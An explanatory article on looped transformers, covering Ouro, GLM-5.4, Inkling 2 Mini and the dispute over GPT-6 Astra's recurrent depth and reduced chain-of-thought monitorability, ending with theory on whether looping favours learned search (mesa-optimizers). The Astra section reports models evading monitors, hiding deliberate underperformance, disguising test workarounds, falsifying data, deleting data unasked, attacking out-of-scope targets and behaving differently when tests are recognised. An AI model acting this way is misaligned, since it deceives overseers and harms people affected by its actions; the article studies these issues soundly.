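Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro to write a chain of thought, using 8.3 million examples. These versions also did well, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, the larger version scored 76.4%, compared with 75.3% for Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3-8B.

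Reinforcement learning then failed to improve the fine-tuned models. The standard software for fast text generation requires every token to pass through the same layers, so it couldn't handle an exit gate. Training with four loops for every token ran normally but didn't improve the models either. The researchers suspect that models this small had little left to learn after so much fine-tuning.

### Storing facts and combining them

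To find out what looping improves, Zhu and colleagues trained much smaller models on artificial tasks. One task was to memorize invented biographies, each giving a person's gender, birth date, university, field of study and employer. The models had 1 million to 40 million parameters, and the number of people ranged from 20,000 to 500,000. Models stored about two bits per parameter whether or not they looped, so a 40-million-parameter model can hold about ten megabytes of such facts.

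In the other task, the model had to evaluate an arithmetic expression in a single forward pass and give the remainder after division by 23. The operators come first, so "+ × 5 7 4" means (5 × 7) + 4, which is 39, and the answer is 16. The model needs to know few facts but has to combine them many times in the right order. The table gives accuracy on expressions of three lengths.

| Model | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
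|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

All the looped models have an effective depth of 12, the same as the model in the bottom row. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than 12 distinct layers, which have four times the parameters. The 12-layer model could have learned four copies of the same three layers, but it didn't with the same training budget. The result was much the same for the untied network in Sesodia and colleagues' hop-following task.

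Six layers run twice did no better than 12 distinct layers on the longest expressions and worse on the others. Looping therefore doesn't always help, and on this task its advantage was largest when a few layers repeated many times. Language models also need parameters to store facts, which favors more distinct layers and fewer loops.

### Past the fourth loop

Ouro can run for more than the four loops it was trained with, but its performance gets worse. The table gives the larger model's scores, using the base version for MMLU and the fine-tuned version for the two mathematics tests.

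| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Eight loops lower the base model's MMLU score by only two points, but they cut the fine-tuned model's OlympiadBench score nearly in half. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer is a single choice, while an olympiad problem takes a long written solution. Each token the model writes depends on the earlier ones, so small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution. The smaller fine-tuned model's score fell less, from 71.6% with four loops to 66.8% with eight.

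Huginn showed almost no such overthinking, perhaps because it used input injection and was trained with a random number of loops. Ouro used neither, but the two models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause from this comparison.

### The price of a loop

A developer could spend the compute for a loop on distinct layers instead. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured what the developer loses by looping. They trained 116 small models, all with an effective depth of 20. Each model has two ordinary layers at the start and two at the end. The 16 steps in between come from 16 distinct layers run once, eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore do nearly the same arithmetic per token, but those with more loops store fewer weights.

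One formula fits all the runs:

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the model's error in predicting new text. N_once is the number of weights the model uses once per token, N_rec the number in the looped block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the constants A, B, α and β describe how quickly the rest of the error falls.

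The exponent φ measures how much running a block again helps, compared with adding a distinct block. If φ were 1, the two would be equally good, and looping would save weights without reducing quality. If φ were 0, the second run would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Take the model that runs eight layers twice. The looped block counts 2^0.46 times, or about 1.38 times. Measured in layers' worth of weights, and leaving out the small table for input injection, the total is

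4 + 1.38 × 8 ≈ 15

This model stores 12 layers, predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 15 layers' worth of weights trained on the same text, and costs as much to run as one with 20. The same calculation for the other designs gives:

| Loops | Layers stored | Layers run | Worth in ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

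The formula also shows why developers stop after a few loops. Each run of a fixed-size block takes the same compute, but the second adds only 38% of what the first contributed, the third 28%, the fourth 23% and the eighth 16%. Schwethelm and colleagues summarize a loop as worth roughly half a block of new layers, but even the second run adds less than that. In their example with four loops, a 410-million-parameter model does as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

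At equal training compute, the looped models' best error was higher than the ordinary models' by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. The researchers then trained one ordinary model and one with four loops on about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs, and the gap was 0.061 nats, equivalent to about 6% higher perplexity. So the gap doesn't seem to disappear with scale, at least over that range. By a rough estimate, Ouro's training used several hundred times more compute than either of those runs, and nobody has measured φ at that scale.

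The value of φ also depends on how developers build and train the model. When Schwethelm and colleagues computed gradients through only the last few loops, as Huginn's developers had, φ fell to 0.38, so the second run added only 30%. The prediction error still improved, probably because each training step used less compute, which left more for training on additional text. A developer who looked only at the error would have wrongly concluded that the loop had improved. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel versions of the latent state between loops, raised φ to 0.65, so the second run added 57%.

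These results all concern error on ordinary text, which depends heavily on stored facts. Schwethelm and colleagues cite other comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse on text prediction and factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning. Ouro's results on artificial tasks show the same pattern. A developer who cares most about mathematics or code might reasonably use a second loop even if it looks like a poor use of compute by this formula.

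### Memory and time

Each loop also stores its own attention data for earlier tokens, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B, and on long texts this data can take up far more memory than the weights. Ouro 1.4B stores 24 × 2 × 2,048 = 98,304 numbers per token for each loop. At two bytes per number, the attention data for a text of about 32,000 tokens takes 6.4 gigabytes with one loop and 26 gigabytes with four, while the weights take less than 3 gigabytes.

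Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one set of attention data while the model writes its answer:

| Data kept | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| First loop only | 18.7 | 8.4 |
| Last loop only | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| Average of the four | 78.7 | 78.5 |

Keeping only the last loop's data cuts memory use to a quarter with little loss in performance, but this works only while the model is generating text. Each loop needs its own data while the model reads the prompt, and sharing data between loops at that stage lowered the GSM8K score by more than ten points.

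The time per token cannot be reduced in a similar way, because the loops have to run one after another. A four-loop model therefore takes roughly four times as long per token as the same layers run once. The user recovers the extra time only if the model writes fewer tokens or replaces a slower, larger model.

### Why repetition makes training unstable

Repeating the same weights can also magnify small problems. Suppose a block stretches the latent state by 20% in one direction each time it runs. The state is then 1.4 times as long in that direction after two loops, 2.1 times after four and 4.3 times after eight. Layers with different weights would tend to stretch the state in different directions, so the stretching would be less likely to build up. Gradients can grow in the same way during training because they pass back through the same weights.

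Zhu and colleagues suspect this kind of build-up caused the spikes in Ouro's training with eight loops. They cut the loops from eight to four, doubled the text in each training step, halved the weight of the entropy term and kept the learning rate low. Training became stable, but with so many changes it's hard to say which mattered most.

Adding loops to an ordinary model that is already trained avoids part of the risk and much of the extra computation, because the model loops only during the last part of its training. But it creates a new difficulty, because when looping begins, the later layers have never processed a state that has passed through the middle layers twice.

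### GLM-5.4

The Chinese company Z.ai took this route with GLM-5.4, its first looped model, which it announced on 23 November 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), Z.ai continued training its existing GLM-5 base model with a loop. The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so the model stores 78 layers but has an effective depth of 106.

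When Z.ai first let the second pass overwrite the state, its values grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. So Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of the update to keep for each token and pass. In the trained model, the first pass makes small changes, with larger ones on harder tokens, and the second writes its full update.

Z.ai also reduced the memory needed to store attention data. To save computation, the base model attends to only a selection of earlier tokens. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the first pass's selection and stored data, and stores new data only for the last 128 tokens. The extra memory therefore stays about the same however long the text is, up to the model's limit of a million tokens. According to Z.ai, selecting tokens again in the second pass would bring almost no benefit.

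The only controlled results come from a smaller model. Z.ai trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the loop. Both versions had the same number of parameters, but the looped one used about 10% more training compute. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions.

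| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench | 50.2 | 53.5 |

The looped version scored higher on all five tests, with the largest gains in mathematics and science. It also wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai interprets this as reasoning moving from the text into the loop. Maier finds that plausible but points out that the extra training could have had the same effect.

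This test is better evidence than a comparison with another company's model, because the two versions differ in little besides the loop. But Z.ai ran the test itself, and 10% more training compute could explain some of the gain. Both versions were also weak, and looping may help a model that solves a fifth of the AIME problems more than one that solves most of them. Z.ai says it tested the loop on models with 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters, but it has published figures only for the 30-billion-parameter model.

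Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4's intelligence is comparable to that of models with two to three trillion parameters. Its announcement includes no benchmark scores to support this. Maier found one comparison in the company's documentation, in which GLM-5.4 beat its predecessor, GLM-5.3, 51.1% of the time, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Z.ai doesn't say what the tasks were, how many there were or who judged them.

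Schwethelm and colleagues' formula suggests that looping alone can't account for the claim. If all the layers are the same size, the model is equivalent to one with 50 + 1.38 × 28 ≈ 89 layers instead of 78, or roughly 850 billion parameters. Even if the second pass were as good as 28 new layers, the total would be about a trillion. The formula comes from tiny models trained from scratch and concerns text prediction, so GLM-5.4 could do better on reasoning. But a gain of three or four times would have to come largely from something else, such as better training data.

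Outsiders cannot yet remove the loop and measure the difference, because Z.ai has not released the weights. The company plans to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening", according to the announcement quoted in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026). Whatever the loop saved in the 30-billion-parameter test, the large model still reasons at length. Z.ai admits that it is prone to what the company calls "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction. In an early outside test of coding at maximum effort, GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competitor.

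### Inkling 2 Mini

Three days before Z.ai's announcement, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model that anyone can download. It has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so its effective depth is 48. It has 26 billion parameters but uses about 3.1 billion of them for any one token. Because some of those are used three times, each token takes as much arithmetic as using 5.4 billion parameters once. Looping suits the model because it is small enough to run on a laptop, where memory is usually scarcer than compute.

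Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) claims that the loop lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. An outside comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), gave the model the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model. Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen, but it used about 2.8 times less compute and finished a task in 9 minutes instead of 38.

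These figures don't contradict the company's claim, since Inkling might have written even more without its loop. The savings in compute come from using a small share of the parameters for each token, while the loop's two extra passes use more compute.

Thinking Machines Lab also trained a research version with a variable number of loops, which better isolates the effect of looping. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that going from one loop to three raised the model's time horizon from 16 to 37 seconds when it answered without written reasoning. A time horizon usually measures how long a task takes a person, so even the higher figure covers only very short tasks. On a test of consecutive logical steps, the model kept improving up to ten loops, although it was trained with at most five.

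Ouro lost accuracy soon after its fourth loop, but a low loop count in training doesn't always set a hard limit. Training with varying loop counts may have made the difference, as it seems to have done for Huginn. The logic test is also the kind of task where extra steps that build on earlier ones should help most. The released model always uses three loops, and the company's figures for ten loops come from a test in which stored knowledge matters little. Z.ai also plans to vary the number of loops, giving harder tokens more of them.

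## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over its recurrent depth

Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab have published how many times their models loop, but OpenAI has not done so for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model reported to use the technique.

### What is known about the architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Its source, an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, also said that the technique makes less of a model's thinking visible.

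Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within a day that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He appears to mean effective depth.

This reply neither confirmed nor denied looping (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does loop. But OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

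| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| Does Astra loop? | The Information reported it, and Pachocki did not deny it |
| How deep is it? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, according to Pachocki |
| Which layers loop, and how many times? | None |
| Can OpenAI raise the loop count after training? | None |

Pachocki's figure rules out the dozens of loops that Huginn can run, but still allows a wide range of loop counts. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, Astra could have an effective depth of up to 200. It could reach that depth by running 100 layers twice, or by using 50 layers and running 30 of them six times (20 + 30 × 6 = 200).

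GPT-4 is also an awkward reference point, because OpenAI compared Astra's monitorability with that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

### What each monitor could see

On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with a long safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company acknowledges in the report that monitors are substantially less able to detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. As recently as March, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

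The main tests come from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and a second model acts as the monitor. The monitor reads part of the record and answers a question about what Astra did. There are three kinds of test:

- Intervention. The testers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
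- Process. The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps Astra took.
- Outcome property. The monitor judges something the testers can check independently, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

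OpenAI ran the tests with three monitors, which differed in what they could read besides the task:

| Monitor | What it reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | The written reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions only | Tool calls, their results and the final output | Higher |
| Full context | Both reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

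Most of the drop in the first row occurred because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, most of the gap closed.

The gap did not close in two tests. In one, which used health questions, the testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's wording was also vaguer in some cases. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to present a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often described the workaround as bypassing a restriction.

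Astra's higher action-only score is only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them, but in others the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out incriminating parts. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found a smaller relative increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

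When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, it succeeded more often than Sol, especially at hiding deliberate underperformance. However, monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts.

### Fewer serious flags

By contrast, Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In the largest, the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models continue from there with simulated tools. A monitor then checked the results for misaligned behaviour. It flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, such as deleting data without asking, and 73 for Sol. It flagged minor cases in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

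A less monitorable model might receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This is a bigger problem for deception than for deleted files, which a monitor can see in the model's actions. Astra's reasoning also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Outside testers reported more mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo warned that Astra recognized tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in the UK institute's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra carried out a full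 attack on targets outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions defined the scope more explicitly.

### What Astra can do without writing

OpenAI expects the risk of evasion to be largely limited to tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought. Looping's most direct effect should be to increase the range of such tasks.

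The UK institute estimated this range for competition mathematics as the time a person needs to solve problems that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

An independent group reached a similar figure using 37 sets of tasks, most of them outside mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The group's earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

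The new estimate depends on a strong assumption. The researchers fit a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the data hardly showed where its success would begin to fall. For the short-answer tasks, the curve gave an implausible estimate of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Excluding the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave an estimate of 9 minutes.

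The scores on individual tasks are more informative. These are the percentages of correct answers without a chain of thought:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

Astra improved most on tasks that require several dependent steps, and it followed chains of up to ten look-ups without error. Looping should produce this pattern, since small looped networks also learned to follow such chains more easily than networks with distinct layers. But Astra gained only six points on Sudoku, which also requires many dependent steps and on which small looped models do very well. A larger or better-trained model without loops could have made the same gains. The comparison also skips Sol, which was released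 between Astra and the model it was compared with.

Another result suggests that depth is not the only limit on Astra's performance. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised its mathematics score by 12 points. The model processes these tokens in parallel, so they add computation without adding depth.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI's researchers attribute the loss of monitorability mainly to greater capability. In the system card, they are "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. They are also fairly confident that training did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. They found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that it was associated with the ability to solve problems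 without written reasoning. They are still investigating why.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, gives three reasons why chains of thought are becoming less reliable for monitoring:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
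- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the trend. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected the UK institute's figure to be 5 to 9 minutes. He also points out that OpenAI's research in March found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. He concludes that something else changed, and the candidates he considers are looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and the growing amount of text about AI monitoring in the training data.

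Forecasts made before Astra support him on the size of the jump. The researchers who made the independent estimate had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. However, both measurements of Astra are uncertain, and a break in the trend doesn't show what caused it.

The two explanations overlap more than the argument suggests. OpenAI's statement about architecture in the system card concerns controllability, while looping should mainly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If the two abilities rise together, as OpenAI found, looping could contribute to both. Looping can also improve pretraining for a given number of parameters, so it could be part of Pachocki's third reason.

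Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's explanation the more worrying one. A developer could remove a loop or correct a training mistake, but if capability itself makes models harder to monitor, every developer will face the same problem.

### An experiment that would decide it

OpenAI could settle much of this by training the looped model and two versions without loops on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning. One version would have as many parameters as the looped model, to show what the loop adds. The other would match its effective depth, to show whether repeating the weights matters or only the extra depth.

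The researchers would then measure each model's accuracy without written reasoning, the length of its chains of thought, its controllability and its monitorability. Because looping may also make a model more capable, they would have to compare versions that perform equally well when allowed to write out their reasoning. If the looped version were still harder to monitor, the architecture would be at least partly responsible. If the versions did not differ, the result would support OpenAI's position. The experiment must include the reinforcement learning because Astra's controllability rose during that stage.

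A full-size test would be very expensive, but smaller models could provide evidence. In Thinking Machines Lab's research version of Inkling 2 Mini, going from one loop to three multiplied the length of task the model could do without written reasoning by 2.3. The UK institute's figures for Sol and Astra differ by a factor of 8.6. If looping has a similar effect in large models, modest looping could explain a noticeable part of Astra's increase over Sol, but probably not all of it.

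### Calls for a shared limit

Before Pachocki replied, critics assumed the worst. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news and asked AI companies not to go further.

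Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique. Within three months, Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai had released or announced looped models, though nothing indicates that they did so because of Astra.

A year before the September dispute, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and its competitors, recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. People on both sides of the dispute had helped write that paper (TNW, 2026). The recommendation did not prevent the dispute, since a developer can consider monitorability and still decide that a small loss is acceptable.

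Critics therefore asked for a specific commitment shared by all the leading laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help establish an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Without one, a laboratory that keeps its models shallow could fall behind those that don't.

The laboratories would have to choose between limiting depth and requiring a minimum monitorability score. Auditors could check a depth limit by inspecting the architecture, but the limit would not cover the causes of reduced monitorability that OpenAI considers more important. A minimum score would cover every cause, but scores vary with the task and with how much the model writes.

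OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit or how OpenAI would measure it. Pachocki also called for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such standards exist.

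Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that chains of thought were not worth organizing the industry around, because they were always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and safety plans that depend on them will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, when nothing is ready to replace it. Shavit has the stronger case for the near term, because reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

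Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI, compared the dispute to debating a listed company's finances online instead of reading its audited accounts, because people were arguing on social media about a technical question with almost no reliable information. He wants legislation that lets independent experts examine the laboratories' architectural decisions and report their views to the government and the public. An auditor with that access could fill in the two empty rows of the table on Astra's architecture without OpenAI having to publish its design.

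### After September

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Korbak and Balesni were the corresponding authors on the 2025 paper about monitorability. Balesni said the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability.

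OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this in an open letter and denied rumours that they had been The Information's source. They also wrote that companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

Korbak's earlier statements cast doubt on the idea that looping caused the drop. In September, while investigating the cause at OpenAI, he said publicly that the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes to the architecture. He was still an employee at the time, but he was openly worried about the trend and had access to evidence that outsiders lack.

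The decline continued with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, OpenAI reported that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card. Monitors that could see both the reasoning and the actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

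## Does looping make internal optimization easier to learn?

Most critics of Astra's reported architecture worried about how much of a model's reasoning people can read. An older concern is that recurrence may change what kind of network training produces. Hubinger and colleagues raised it in 2019, when they described the conditions under which training might produce a mesa-optimizer. They could not test those conditions at the time and called them very poorly understood.

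### Why training might favour search

In their account, training can spend its effort in two ways. It can refine rules that give good answers directly, or it can build a network that searches for an answer to each new problem. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can spend P bits, and there are N kinds of problem that each need a different policy. If the network's own search contributes x bits per problem, and building that search costs f(x) bits of training, the total effort behind each answer is

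(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search that contributes 5 bits to each kind of problem uses 400 of it, leaving 600 for rules. With 10 kinds of problem, rules alone provide 100 bits each, while rules plus search provide 600/10 + 5 = 65. With 1,000 kinds, rules alone provide 1 bit each, and rules plus search provide 5.6. The two are equal at 80 kinds, and search is better above that. This is only a toy model, but it shows why Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour mesa-optimizers.

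They also expect a preference for compact solutions to favour search. A general method for finding routes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training strongly favoured short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even when trained on a single maze.

Hubinger and colleagues note that recurrent networks can carry out a wider range of computations, and can store intermediate results and continue computing from them. They also list weight sharing among the constraints that push training towards simple solutions. A penalty on running time, such as Graves's ponder cost, should have the opposite effect because it favors rules worked out in advance.

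The remaining condition is that training must be able to find a search procedure. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it will find such a procedure only if partial versions of it already improve the results.

### One copy or many

A reader commenting on *Inductive biases stick around*, a 2019 post by Hubinger, applies this reasoning to layers. Optimization algorithms are short because they repeat one cycle. But a simple feed-forward network uses each weight only once per forward pass, so it has to learn every repetition separately. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of another. The commenter names recurrent networks as the exception.

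Suppose one round of search takes four layers and a task needs eight rounds. An ordinary network has to learn the same mechanism eight times, in 32 layers, and gradient descent adjusts each copy separately. A looped network stores the mechanism once, so any improvement to it applies to all eight rounds. Looping should therefore make search easier to learn and require fewer parameters.

The difference is smaller for models that write a chain of thought. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that such a model is already a loop that produces one token per iteration. An ordinary language model can therefore reuse a search step from one token to the next, and looping adds reuse within a single forward pass. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped transformer can simulate T written steps with T loops.

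The full argument that looping favours search depends on four premises:

- Search needs more dependent steps than an ordinary network's layers allow.
- Training finds a repeated procedure more easily when the weights are tied.
- Training prefers compact solutions.
- The compact, repeated procedure that training finds is a search.

### What extra depth makes possible

A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, which are roughly those a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ excludes graph connectivity and some kinds of state tracking, such as following a ball under five cups through a long series of shuffles.

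Merrill and Sabharwal prove that looped transformers can solve both problems if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. To follow the ball, the network combines each pair of neighbouring shuffles into one, and repeats this until one shuffle is left, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. In an ordinary transformer, the construction takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n shuffles, which is 29 layers for 64 shuffles and 45 for 1,024.

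Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar relationship when they trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Doubling the sequence length that a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model extended that length by only about seven rearrangements.

These results show that depth helps, but not that repeating the same weights does. An ordinary transformer can represent every procedure that a looped one of the same depth can, so looping extends what a network can compute only if the loop count can grow with the input.

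Even logarithmic depth is not enough for every problem that might call for search. Under another standard conjecture, it is too little to decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent, which an ordinary computer program can do quickly. A network would need far more loops for this than the two to four that the looped language models run. The first premise is therefore true for long enough inputs, but a deep ordinary network still has enough layers for a short search.

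### Learning the repeated step

Experiments tell us more than theory does about whether tied weights help training find a procedure. Saunshi and colleagues compared a block of k layers run once, the same block looped L times, and an ordinary stack of k × L distinct layers.

The first task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate sums. The second was to follow a chain of 32 look-ups through a string of 256 letters, each time finding an earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. The third was to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles in which each quantity depended on others. The table gives accuracy on each task. The deep networks had 12, 6 and 8 layers respectively, and the looped networks reached the same depths by repeating a single layer.

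| Network | 32 numbers | 32 look-ups | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Distinct layers, same depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

The looped networks needed far fewer parameters, but networks without loops learned to solve the tasks just as well. The results therefore show that a network can solve these tasks by storing one step and repeating it, but not that one step is easier to learn than many.

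The hop-following networks of Sesodia and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since the looped version learned the task at a learning rate where the untied version always failed. At a lower rate, where both usually succeeded, the looped network took an average of 45,000 training steps to reach a solution, compared with 55,000 for the untied one. At a still lower rate, each succeeded in only one of five runs. Looping made training less sensitive to the learning rate, but the untied network could also learn the task.

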